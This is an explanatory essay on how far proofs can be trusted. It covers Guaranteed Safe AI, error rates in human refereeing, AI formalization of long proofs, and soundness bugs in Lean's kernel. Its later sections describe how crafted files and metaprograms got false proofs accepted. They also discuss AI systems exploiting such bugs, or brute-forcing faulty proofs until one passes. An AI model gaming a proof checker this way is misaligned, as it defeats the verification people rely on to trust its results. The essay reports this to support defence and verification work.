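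ARIA's programme grew out of a more ambitious idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which argues that testing cannot justify enough confidence in very capable AI systems and that their developers should have to supply a quantitative guarantee. Its 17 authors, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose combining three components. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's actions. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

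CompCert needed no world model, because its specification concerns only the programs that go in and come out. A proof that an AI's action won't harm anyone does need one, because harm depends on what happens after the action. The specification for an AI is also harder to write. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. "Harm" is vague, and a measurable substitute that usually tracks it may stop tracking it once a capable AI tries to score well on the substitute.

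They accept that any world model will contain errors, and they give a simple way to allow for this. Suppose that at each step the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, and that according to the model the AI stays safe for $n$ steps. The probability that it stays safe in reality is then at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

If $\epsilon$ is 1 in 10,000, this gives 90 percent for 1,000 steps but only 37 percent for 10,000. To guarantee 99 percent for 10,000 steps, $\epsilon$ must be about one in a million. If that figure were estimated by comparing the model's predictions with what happened, the rule of three would require about 3 million steps without an error. The guarantee would then rest partly on this error-free record, and it would hold only while the world kept behaving as it did during those steps.

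In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody has such a proof about a machine's effects in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their proofs did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

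Dickson's main example is proving that a DNA synthesis machine cannot make anything harmful. Dickson argues that researchers would need to simulate a whole human body for years to predict precisely what a new virus would do. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a proof, a buyer could not easily check that it applied to the machine they received.

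Some of the replies correct Dickson's account of the proposal. Martinez Suñe pointed out that the specification can itself allow a small probability of harm, so the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero. In early 2025 Ammann, one of the proposal's 17 authors, published a longer reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which argues that a world model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. It doesn't have to predict an exact temperature if it correctly predicts that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees.

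For DNA, Ammann suggests comparing every protein that a virus's genes encode with every protein on the surface of human cells. If none of the pairs could let the virus into a cell, the virus cannot infect anyone. This check errs on the side of caution, since it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

Ammann's suggestion would avoid simulating a body, but checking how viruses enter cells would not prove a sequence harmless. The check would miss a harmful sequence inserted directly into a cell with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, a possibility Dickson had mentioned. It also needs a reliable model of how proteins interact. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that such proposals would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann agrees that the full plan is too hard at present but expects AI to speed up the work.

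Dalrymple and colleagues give a more general answer to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a model good enough for one harmful plan to succeed may leave out other dangerous plans, and a proof of safety has to cover them all. They are more convincing when they say that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in theirs the assumptions are at least written down for others to examine.

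The two sides now disagree more about what to call the approach than about what to build. Ammann does not recommend it for chatbots, because language is too open-ended, and considers it better suited to managing electrical grids or supply chains. In those systems, a monitor could compare events with the model's predictions and switch to a simpler backup controller when they diverged, so the proof would have to cover only a short period at a time. Dickson expects verification to keep making software, cars and drones safer, but objects to the word "guarantee". One commenter on Ammann's reply thought monitoring was an excellent idea but would be pointless if the guarantee were real.

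By May 2026 Ammann had concluded that governments were unlikely to agree soon to require powerful AI to operate behind verified "gatekeepers", one of the programme's original aims. The programme's description still lists as an open problem how an outsider can know that a proof applies to the system in question. Dickson made the same point about the machine on the bench.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes AI agents that learn a model of their surroundings that tools can verify, and that measure the model's errors as they go. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) cautions that accurate predictions do not make a world model safe to rely on. Mistakes in what the system observes, remembers or plans can still lead to dangerous decisions, and these mistakes can persist when the model is updated.

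## How reliable are people at checking proofs?

Software checks formal proofs, but mathematicians and cryptographers still write most of their proofs for human readers. A faulty proof looks just like a correct one until somebody notices the error, so readers can trust even a correct proof only as much as they trust the checking.

### What a referee's approval is worth

Before publishing a proof, a journal usually asks one or more *referees*, experts in the subject, to check it. Suppose 90 percent of the proofs a journal receives are correct, and its referee passes 95 percent of the correct ones but also 20 percent of the faulty ones. The odds that a proof is correct start at 9 to 1, and the referee's approval multiplies them by the likelihood ratio:

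$$\frac{0.90}{0.10}\times\frac{0.95}{0.20} = 42.75$$

Out of 1,000 proofs, this referee passes 855 correct ones and 20 faulty ones. The odds that a passed proof is correct are therefore 42.75 to 1, a probability of about 98 percent.

The probability that an approved proof is correct depends on the referee and on what share of the proofs the journal receives are correct. The table gives this probability for three referees, each of whom passes 95 percent of correct proofs.

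| Share of proofs received that are correct | Referee passes 5% of faulty proofs | Referee passes 20% | Referee passes 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.4% | 97.7% | 93.4% |
| 50% | 95.0% | 82.6% | 61.3% |
| 10% | 67.9% | 34.5% | 15.0% |

The bottom row might describe announced solutions to a famous problem, most of which are wrong. If the referee who misses one error in five passes such a solution, it is still more likely to be wrong than right.

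Nobody knows the true figures. In Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues' *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2024), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport cites evidence that about a third of refereed mathematics papers contain significant errors. If he is right, the starting figure of 90 percent is far too high. Refereeing is unlikely to increase the share of faulty proofs, so roughly a third or more of the proofs that journals receive would be faulty. If referees were as accurate as the one in the example, the share would be about 70 percent. Other fields may do no better. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that an AI checker found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper in 2,500 published papers about AI, most often in the mathematics and formulas.

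### How mathematicians judge short proofs

Researchers have tested how well mathematicians spot errors, though mostly with short, elementary proofs. In an experiment at Loughborough University, 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students each judged six such proofs. Three contained clear mistakes, and the mathematicians reliably rejected these while the students did not. The mathematicians disagreed about the other three. They split six to six over an argument involving the number $e$, so two chosen at random would have disagreed more than half the time. One mathematician objected that she couldn't tell which definitions the argument started from, although she suspected it worked.

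In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) gave 109 research mathematicians the same calculus argument and again found that they disagreed substantially about whether it was valid. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians. Participants who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Someone who rejects a proof can usually point to a particular step, while someone who accepts it has only failed to find anything wrong, like a tester who has looked for exploits and found none.

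Two mathematicians may disagree about whether a proof is valid because one has missed an error, or because they have different standards for how much a proof may leave to the reader. In *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians whether five arguments were valid proofs. There was strong agreement that the ordinary proofs were valid, but disagreement about an argument that relied on a picture and another that relied on a computer. The mathematicians knew that many colleagues might not share their view of these two arguments, which suggests that differing standards explain at least part of the disagreement.

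Judgments also depend on who the reader thinks wrote the proof. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof* describes interviews with nine mathematicians about six arguments, which were attributed either to other mathematicians or to students. The mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on the supposed author. Nine people are too few to measure the size of this effect, but it could matter in peer review, because referees often know the author's name.

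Mathematicians may not describe accurately how they check proofs. In a large survey, 92 percent agreed that they often skim a proof in a respected journal for its main ideas before reading it line by line. But *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* reports an experiment that tracked experts' eye movements as they read whole research papers and found no evidence of skimming.

### How errors add up in a long proof

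None of these experiments shows how often a referee misses an error in a research paper, which may take months to check. Length alone makes a difference. Suppose each step of a proof has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error that nobody notices, and that the steps are independent. The chance of at least one unnoticed error in 1,000 steps is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{1000} \approx 9.5\%$$

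If a reader has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of missing an error at each step of a proof where one could occur, the chance of at least one such slip over 10,000 steps is 63 percent. David Hume raised a similar worry about all long reasoning in 1739. Yudkowsky's remark that ten thousand steps are as reliable as ten was about proofs checked by machines, and it doesn't apply to proofs checked by people.

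Real errors are less evenly spread. An author who misunderstands a definition may repeat the mistake wherever the definition is used, while a routine stretch of algebra may contain no mistakes. If errors always came in groups of five, 1,000 steps with the same average number of errors would have only a 2 percent chance of containing any. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives an example from a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checking by AI models found nothing wrong. OSVerify, an AI system for refereeing papers, then found a single error that affected three places and suggested a fix for each.

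The calculation also treats every error as fatal, although authors can repair many of them. If they could repair nine errors out of ten, the chance that a proof of 1,000 steps contains one they can't repair would fall from 9.5 percent to about 1 percent. OSVerify also found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints that OpenAI had released. The company's internal reviewers had missed all of these mistakes. Experts confirmed them, but the preprints' main conclusions still held after revision.

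### Faulty proofs and false theorems

An error in a proof removes a reason to believe the theorem but doesn't show that the theorem is false. In 1879 the English barrister Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. If the countries around an uncoloured one already used all four colours, Kempe freed a colour by swapping two colours along a chain of countries. In the hardest case he made two such swaps at once. In 1890 Percy Heawood drew a map on which the two swaps interfere and leave neighbours with the same colour. Another proof from the same period also went unrefuted for eleven years.

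Kempe's theorem was nevertheless true, and his method was useful. Heawood used it to prove that five colours are enough. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken extended the method, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases, and proved that four colours are enough.

In 1970 Noel Baker, a leading researcher on what happens when a function is applied over and over, published a theorem that others relied on for half a century. Bayer and colleagues describe how Julien Duval then noticed a flaw in the proof. Lasse Rempe and David Sixsmith showed that a key step is false even for a function as simple as $e^z + z$, and that Baker's method could not be repaired. In 2024 nobody knew whether the theorem was true. Some later results that depended on it had become open questions again, including a few that were 35 years old.

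A theorem can also be false in a way that hardly troubles mathematicians. "Any number divided by itself gives 1" is false because of zero, and adding the word "nonzero" makes it true. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that when researchers translated the main statements of 50 papers from this journal, one of the most prestigious in mathematics, into formal language, they found that seven lacked an assumption of this kind. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial, but the theorems were false without them.

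Attackers look for such exceptions, so security proofs are less forgiving of small gaps than most of mathematics. OCB2, for example, encrypts a message and adds a tag, a short value that lets the receiver detect tampering. Phillip Rogaway published it with a proof of security in 2004, and it became part of an international standard in 2009. The proof relied on a result about one of the method's building blocks, which holds only if nobody uses the block in two different ways with the same setting. A sender who followed the rules never did this, but an attacker could make the receiver do it by sending a shortened message. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu used this gap to forge messages that the receiver would accept. They needed to see the encryption of only one message of their choice. Other researchers soon extended the attack to reading messages.

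The signature scheme of Boldyreva and colleagues, MIRI's example of an error in a proof, failed in the same way two years after publication. In both cases the security claim was false, so no proof could have made the original design secure, and the designers had to change it. The attack on OCB2 did not work on Rogaway's earlier and later versions of OCB, and the researchers who broke OCB2 proposed repairs with their own security proofs.

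Mathematicians often have reasons besides its proof to believe a theorem, such as the many maps that people had coloured with four colours. A new cipher has a much shorter record, so an error in its proof may remove most of the evidence that it is secure.

### The referees who ran out of energy

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture, from 1611, is that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than about 74 percent of space, the density of oranges in a grocer's stack. Hales's student Samuel Ferguson did part of the work on the proof, which consisted of about 300 pages of text and a large body of computer calculations.

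The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to a panel of twelve referees. After four years their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99 percent certain it was correct but could not certify all the calculations. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that the referees had put an unprecedented amount of energy into checking it and had none left. The journal published the proof in 2005 anyway.

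Hales was not satisfied with 99 percent certainty, so in 2003 he started a project called Flyspeck to turn the argument into a formal proof. He and his collaborators finished it in August 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle, and confirmed that the referees had been right about the conjecture. But twelve experts had worked for four years and were still only 99 percent certain, and most proofs receive a small fraction of that attention.

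### The enormous theorem

The longest proof that people have written is of a theorem called the classification of finite simple groups. A *group* is a mathematical description of symmetry. For example, the 24 ways of turning a cube so that it looks the same form a group. Every finite group breaks down into *simple* groups, much as a number breaks down into primes. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which consist of 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions.

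Like a security claim, this theorem covers every case, so one missing group would refute it. An earlier, narrower classification did omit a group. Thompson (1974) reported the omission in *Nonsolvable finite groups all of whose local subgroups are solvable, VI*, the last paper of a series that classified one kind of simple group. His main theorem was false as he had stated it, and he corrected it by adding the missing group to the list.

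About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that it was complete, but a large part was missing. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled that gap in 2004 with another 1,221 pages.

Checking all this formally once seemed impractical. *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (Bernstein, 2025) quotes Hales's 2008 estimate that a person needs a week to formalize one textbook page. At that rate, 15,000 pages would take one person about 290 years. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math completed the formal check in 24 days. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43 million lines of Lean.

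Most of the problems the work uncovered were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). But 34 were what the company calls noteworthy deviations from the published record. Some were claims that have counterexamples, Самойлова (2026) reports in *ИИ-агенты Axiom Math формализовали доказательство самой длинной теоремы в истории математики*.

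The most serious problem was in the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which helps mathematicians identify a large group from smaller groups inside it. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the agents worked from a proof that John Walter had published in 1986. Walter had claimed that a certain operation, applied to any group in one family, always gives another group in that family. The agents found a counterexample. Axiom then consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two of the mathematicians behind the original classification, who sketched a new route based on a theory of Solomon's from 1976. The agents completed it by proving a new theorem.

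The list of simple groups did not change, but Walter's error had been in print for 40 years, in a proof that many experts considered one of the great achievements of their century. Thirty-four noteworthy problems in 15,000 pages is about one every 440 pages. If they occurred at random, a 15,000-page proof would almost certainly contain several, and a 20-page paper would have roughly a 4 percent chance of containing one. That is much lower than Lamport's estimate of one paper in three, perhaps because Axiom and Lamport counted different things, or because specialists had studied these articles for decades.

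### Social process or authority?

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), by Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, argues that mathematicians need more than a proof to believe a theorem. They also explain the theorem to colleagues, teach it, simplify it, generalize it and use it in other work. An important theorem becomes credible through this process because an error would probably have been noticed along the way. Most theorems never get this attention. The paper cites the mathematician Stanisław Ulam's estimate that his colleagues published 200,000 theorems a year, nearly all of which other people ignored.

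They used this argument against formal verification. They thought a proof that a program is correct would be so long and dull that nobody would discuss it over coffee, so it could never earn the same trust. Bernstein also quotes their claim that for almost all theorems, "no such deduction [in formal logic] ever took place or ever will".

The classification of finite simple groups supports the view that theorems become credible through a social process. Mathematicians used the classification for decades, and when a computer finally checked it, the theorem held and the broken parts of the proof could be repaired. Baker's theorem is evidence against that view. Several researchers found Baker's flawed method so useful that they adapted and generalized it without noticing the flaw, which spread the error for 50 years before anyone exposed it.

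Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, fears that the social process often amounts to trusting the right people. He told Vice in 2019 that a new proof may cite 20 papers, one of them a thousand pages long, and that many mathematicians will assume the long paper is sound if a respected senior colleague has used it. He gave the example of Andrew Wiles's 1990s proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard believed that "no human, alive or dead, knows all the details", and that mathematicians accepted the proof because their "elders" had. He thought there was a small chance that some great result was unsound.

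QOSHE's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026) reports that Axiom's software found a gap in the proof of a well-known theorem by Robert Aumann, who had stated an assumption in 1976 without proving it. Scott Kominers of Harvard, who had taught the theorem dozens of times, asked his colleagues about the gap, and they said Aumann knew about it.

No researcher can check every result they use, so they have to rely on experts. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* calls this a "trust bottleneck" and notes that mathematicians tend to rely on people they know and journals they trust. This works as long as somebody has read the details, but Buzzard worries that later readers can't tell whether anyone has.

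His main example is now out of date. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude model had written a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* quotes Buzzard as saying that the proof assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. The proof is 13 million lines long, so there is still no human who knows all the details, but belief in the theorem no longer depends on trusting senior mathematicians.

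De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that people would not read such proofs, but many mathematicians trust them anyway. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026. The proof has about 17 million lines, and Alpöge says a printed version would be far too long for anyone to check. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the proof through its checker and declared "full confidence" in it.

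The mathematician Efim Zelmanov, another contributor to *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, holds that the purpose of a proof is understanding. If a computer verified a proof in which he could see no big ideas, he would probably keep thinking about the problem as if nothing had happened. His view is a reason to want more than a formal proof, but it doesn't make the theorem any less certain.

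People must still check that the formal statement is the intended one. Five physicists did this in November 2026 for OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, is well defined. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they compared the Lean version of the problem with the original. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof, which was written in ordinary language.

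Comparing statements is far less work than reading a thousand pages, but people make mistakes at this too. The researchers who translated the 50 theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics* into Lean reviewed every statement by hand. AI models then audited the translations and found mistakes in 11 of them.

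## How can proof-checking software accept a false proof?

In July 2026, Lean's kernel, the part that decides whether a proof is valid, accepted a false proof about one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. A month earlier, Lean's home page had advertised that the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness". People believe the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is too long to read, because Lean's checker accepted it.

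### What a kernel does

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and the same is true of factoring. Finding the factors of a huge number takes enormous computing power, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors together, even if the program that found them had bugs.

Proof assistants rely on this difference. Large, complicated programs search for a proof and write it out in full, and the kernel checks every step, so users don't have to trust the search programs. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) says Lean's kernel has about 5,000 lines of code, few enough for a person to audit, while the surrounding tools and library have millions.

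The design works well against ordinary mistakes. For example, grind, one of Lean's automatic proof-writing tools, sometimes treated two ways of writing the same number as different numbers. This once led it to produce a faulty proof, which the kernel rejected, according to release notes from Lean (2026).

The kernel checks a proof by comparing types. An expression's *type* is the kind of thing it stands for. For example, 3 has the type "whole number". In Lean, a statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. A proof of "if A then B" is a function $f$ that turns any proof $a$ of A into a proof $f(a)$ of B. The kernel accepts $f(a)$ after confirming that $a$ has the type that $f$ requires. It should reject $f(c)$ if $c$ proves something else.

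A *soundness bug* is a programming error that lets a checker accept a proof of something false. Researchers usually demonstrate one by proving "False", a statement that by definition has no proof, or an equation such as 0 = 1. A checker that accepts either proof can be made to accept a proof of any statement, including that the bank's login page is secure.

1. The bug provides a proof that 0 = 1.
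2. "Either 0 = 1 or the login page is secure" then has a proof too, because an "either-or" statement needs only one true half.
3. Lean also has a genuine proof that 0 is not 1, which rules out the first half.
4. The second half must therefore hold, so the login page is "secure".

The same steps would prove that the page is insecure. A soundness bug in an obscure part of the logic can therefore affect a theorem about any subject.

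### What users have to trust

The *trusted base* of a proof is everything that must work correctly for the proof to mean what it appears to mean. In Lean, it includes at least six things.

| Part | What users assume about it |
|---|---|
| Kernel | It accepts only proofs that follow the rules |
| Software under the kernel | The compiler, runtime and arithmetic library carry out the kernel's instructions correctly |
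| Hardware | The processor and memory make no errors that affect the result |
| Logic | The rules do not contradict one another |
| Axioms | Everything the proof takes for granted is true |
| Statement | The theorem means what its readers think it means |

*Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that Lean's logic is slightly stronger than the set theory mathematicians usually treat as their foundation. Most proofs also use three standard axioms. Authors can add others, and Lean has a command that lists every axiom behind a theorem. An author who hasn't yet proved a step can write "sorry" in its place. Lean then treats the step as an axiom, so the list also shows when a proof is unfinished.

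### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture, now nearly a century old, is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to prove the conjecture false. It contained no "sorry", and Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later and released it that day in Lean 4.32.2. This timeline comes mostly from the developers' account, which skybrian excerpted on the discussion site Tildes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness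 bug #14576*.

The bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. An author defines an *inductive type* by listing the ways to build its members. A list of numbers, for example, is either empty or a number followed by a list of numbers. An author could also define a family tree as a person together with a list of family trees. This definition is *nested* because the new type appears inside another type, "list". The kernel checks a nested definition by generating a simpler version and checking that. In this example, the simpler version has a special-purpose type for lists of family trees.

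Many types have parameters, such as the kind of thing that a list contains. A *phantom parameter* is one that doesn't appear in any of the type's rules for building a member. When the kernel wrote its simpler version of a definition, it dropped the phantom parameters. It then checked only the simpler version before accepting the original, so it never checked what the author had put in those parameters.

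Kumar's file had a nonsensical expression in such a place. A *projection* reads one field of a record, as in "the balance of this account". The expression applied a projection to the wrong kind of record, as in "the balance of this postcode". Once the kernel had accepted the definition, the file could use the mismatch to derive False, and from False the negation of the conjecture.

Nanoda did check phantom parameters, so this bug alone would not have fooled it. But its old version didn't check that a projection matched the kind of record it was reading, so it accepted the expression that Lean's kernel had never examined. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and the fix had come out a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suggested that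 the reports came close together because models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available.

An author writing ordinary Lean code could not have triggered the bug by accident, because another part of Lean checks such definitions before they reach the kernel. Kumar's file avoided this check by using a *metaprogram*, a program that runs inside Lean and can send definitions directly to the kernel.

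Security researchers rated the bug's severity as they would for a flaw in any other software. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* rates it 6.8 out of 10, or "medium", because an attacker must first get someone to run a malicious metaprogram, for example by hiding it in a library. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, rated it 7.1, or "high", and published a proof that 0 = 1. He pointed out that the highest levels of Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, require formal evidence. Anyone who had produced such evidence with an affected version of Lean would need to check it again.

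### A summer of soundness bugs

Other researchers had already used AI to look for soundness bugs. In March 2026, Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6 look for proofs of False, and it found seven in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. The experts' hints for the two systems were unequal, so this doesn't show that Lean's kernel was better. Lean's result also came from only one attacker. Brossard and VulnCheck list every earlier version of Lean 4 as affected by the Collatz bug, so the bug was already there when Claude found nothing.

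Patrick Hulin found another bug in Lean's kernel with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it in Lean 4.32.1 on 22 July, three days before Kumar published his file. Authors can mark a definition as opaque, which hides its contents from later proofs. The kernel had not been checking these definitions for undefined variables. According to the release notes, only a malicious metaprogram running alongside the kernel could exploit this, and such a program already had more direct ways to get bad proofs accepted.

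The developers then searched the kernel themselves. The notes for Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list five definite soundness bugs, including the two from July. Less than two weeks later, a patch fixed three more, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models and reported. The notes for version 4.34.0 describe these three bugs.

- The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal by definition. Its test never matches unequal expressions, but it misses some equal ones. It might confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, yet fail to see that A equals C. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had already matched, so after the first two comparisons it would say yes to the third. Its answers therefore depended on the order of the questions. A specially built file used this to get the kernel to accept a definition whose parts disagreed.
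- Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. One proof that some number is greater than 1 might use 2, and another might use 3. If an author could extract the number from each proof, equal proofs would give 2 = 3, so the kernel forbids this. But when it couldn't work out whether something was a proof, it assumed that it wasn't and allowed the extraction. Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof too.
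- Lean's runtime counts how many times a program refers to each object in memory, so that it can reuse the space when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could create enough references to make the counter overflow. The runtime would then release memory that the kernel was still using, and the attacker could turn this into a proof of False.

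The third bug was in GMP, a library that the kernel depends on for arithmetic with very large numbers. Older versions of GMP could make Lean give unsound results in rare cases, and some official Linux releases had used one. In the same patch, the developers began to require a newer version. They also limited each number the kernel will compute to 128 megabytes, or roughly 300 million digits, to keep GMP within the range where people have used it most.

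### Honest mistakes and deliberate attacks

All three of Selsam's bugs need a deliberately constructed input, as did the Collatz bug. They matter to someone who checks strangers' proofs, but hardly at all to a mathematician who checks her own. Lean's official guide, *Validating a Lean Proof*, makes the same distinction between "honest" proofs, which may contain mistakes, and "malicious" ones. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones.

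An AI system can get a false proof accepted by making many attempts, even without bad intentions. If one faulty proof in a million triggers a bug that gets it accepted, a mathematician who makes a mistake can be almost certain that the kernel will reject the proof. But a program that generates a million faulty proofs and keeps whatever passes has a 63 percent chance of keeping at least one, if the attempts are independent.

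A model that learns from its failures could do better. After the Collatz case, Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, said that AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs", and he expected this to keep happening.

Lean's guide describes four checks, each stricter than the one before.

| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Two blue ticks in the editor | The kernel has accepted a complete proof of this theorem |
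| The list of axioms | Reveals gaps in earlier results and any extra assumptions |
| lean4checker | Sends the stored proofs through the kernel again, which exposes statements that skipped it |
| comparator | Builds the proof in a sandbox, rechecks it, and compares the theorem with a statement the user wrote separately |

A faster tool may leave out some of this protection. *AXLE* (2026) describes one, meant for cooperative users, that assumes the kernel has checked every statement in a file. If someone turns off kernel checking and inserts a false statement, this tool accepts it, but lean4checker does not.

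Even comparator relies on Lean's kernel. Of the five soundness bugs in the August release notes, two could get past comparator, including the one in the Collatz case.

A few problems could also affect an honest user. An unlucky calculation could trigger the errors in GMP without any metaprogram. Lean may also mishandle the kernel's records when it processes several proofs at once, but lean4checker can catch this.

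*Native evaluation* is a more common reason for caution. The kernel is slow at long calculations, so users can instead have Lean compile a calculation into machine code, run it, and accept the answer as an axiom. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026), for example, proves once that a specialized checking program is correct and then runs the compiled program. But Lean's compiler must then also be trusted, and lean4checker and comparator can't check the result.

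In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which presents a short "proof" using native evaluation. The "proof" relies on a function that extracts part of a piece of text. The function should return nothing when given an astronomically large starting position. Its logical definition did return nothing, but the compiled version returned the whole text. One calculation therefore proved that the result was empty, another proved that it contained "a truly marvelous proof", and the theorem followed from the contradiction.

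The kernel had no bug here. It accepted the compiled answer because the author had told it to, and the list of axioms included the extra assumption. An honest author is unlikely to ask for text at that position, but a similar mismatch in a more ordinary function could mislead someone who never checked the list.

### Can a smaller kernel help?

A kernel with fewer features has fewer places for bugs. Carneiro (2024) recounts in *Lean4Lean* that Lean's designers wanted a simpler kernel than that of Coq (now Rocq), partly because soundness bugs were periodically reported in Coq. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel in any of its releases. For Lean 4, the developers added kernel features to improve performance, including large-number arithmetic, which the GMP library performs, nested inductive types and built-in projections. Carneiro writes that this introduced some soundness bugs.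 The Collatz file later exploited errors in how two checkers handled nested types and projections.

Removing built-in arithmetic would make Lean's kernel much too slow for many calculations. In Lean's logic, every whole number is either 0 or the number after another one, so 1,000,000 is a million steps from 0.

A small kernel may also contain errors. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post about the Collatz case on the blog Machine Logic. He adds that, for all he knows, someone will discover a monstrous new one tomorrow.

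Testing helps less with soundness bugs than with most others. Carneiro explains that they are rare and usually involve a problem the developer never thought of, and so never tested for. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site where anyone can submit a checker, runs each one on valid and invalid proofs. Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* reports that one experimental checker rejected all 49 invalid proofs, but these cover only errors somebody has already thought of.

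### Can a proof assistant check itself?

Another remedy is to prove that the checker is correct. Carneiro wrote a new checker, Lean4Lean, in Lean so that he could prove theorems about it. It can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and takes 20 to 50 percent longer than the official kernel. By 2026 he had proved parts of Lean4Lean correct, and the work had exposed one soundness bug, since fixed.

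The verification of Carneiro's checker, Lean4Lean, is unfinished and does not cover Lean's official kernel. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis* nevertheless lists it among its reasons to trust that kernel, as if it were complete. Lean4Lean also had the Collatz bug, because Carneiro had adapted its treatment of inductive types from the official kernel. Completing the verification would have exposed the missing check.

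To finish, Carneiro needs to show that an expression can't have two types that really differ. He thought he had proved this on paper in earlier work, but later found an error in the proof. In 2024 he listed the result as a conjecture, which he still believes. POPL's *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026), a conference talk summary, says that the argument for the soundness of Lean's logic has no formal proof yet.

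If someone formally proves that a checker is correct, some kernel still has to check that proof, and a kernel with a soundness bug may accept a faulty one. A second kernel could check the proof again, but it could also have a bug. This regress isn't very damaging in practice, because an accidental error in the proof would get through only if it happened to trigger a bug. But someone trying to get a bad checker accepted could deliberately look for such a bug.

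Gödel's second theorem sets a stricter limit. Suppose a checker accepts exactly the proofs that follow the rules of a theory $T$, and someone has proved, within $T$ itself, that everything the checker accepts is true.

1. False is not true, so the checker accepts no proof of False.
2. The checker accepts every proof that follows the rules of $T$, so no such proof leads to False.
3. This means that $T$ is consistent, and the argument so far has taken place within $T$.
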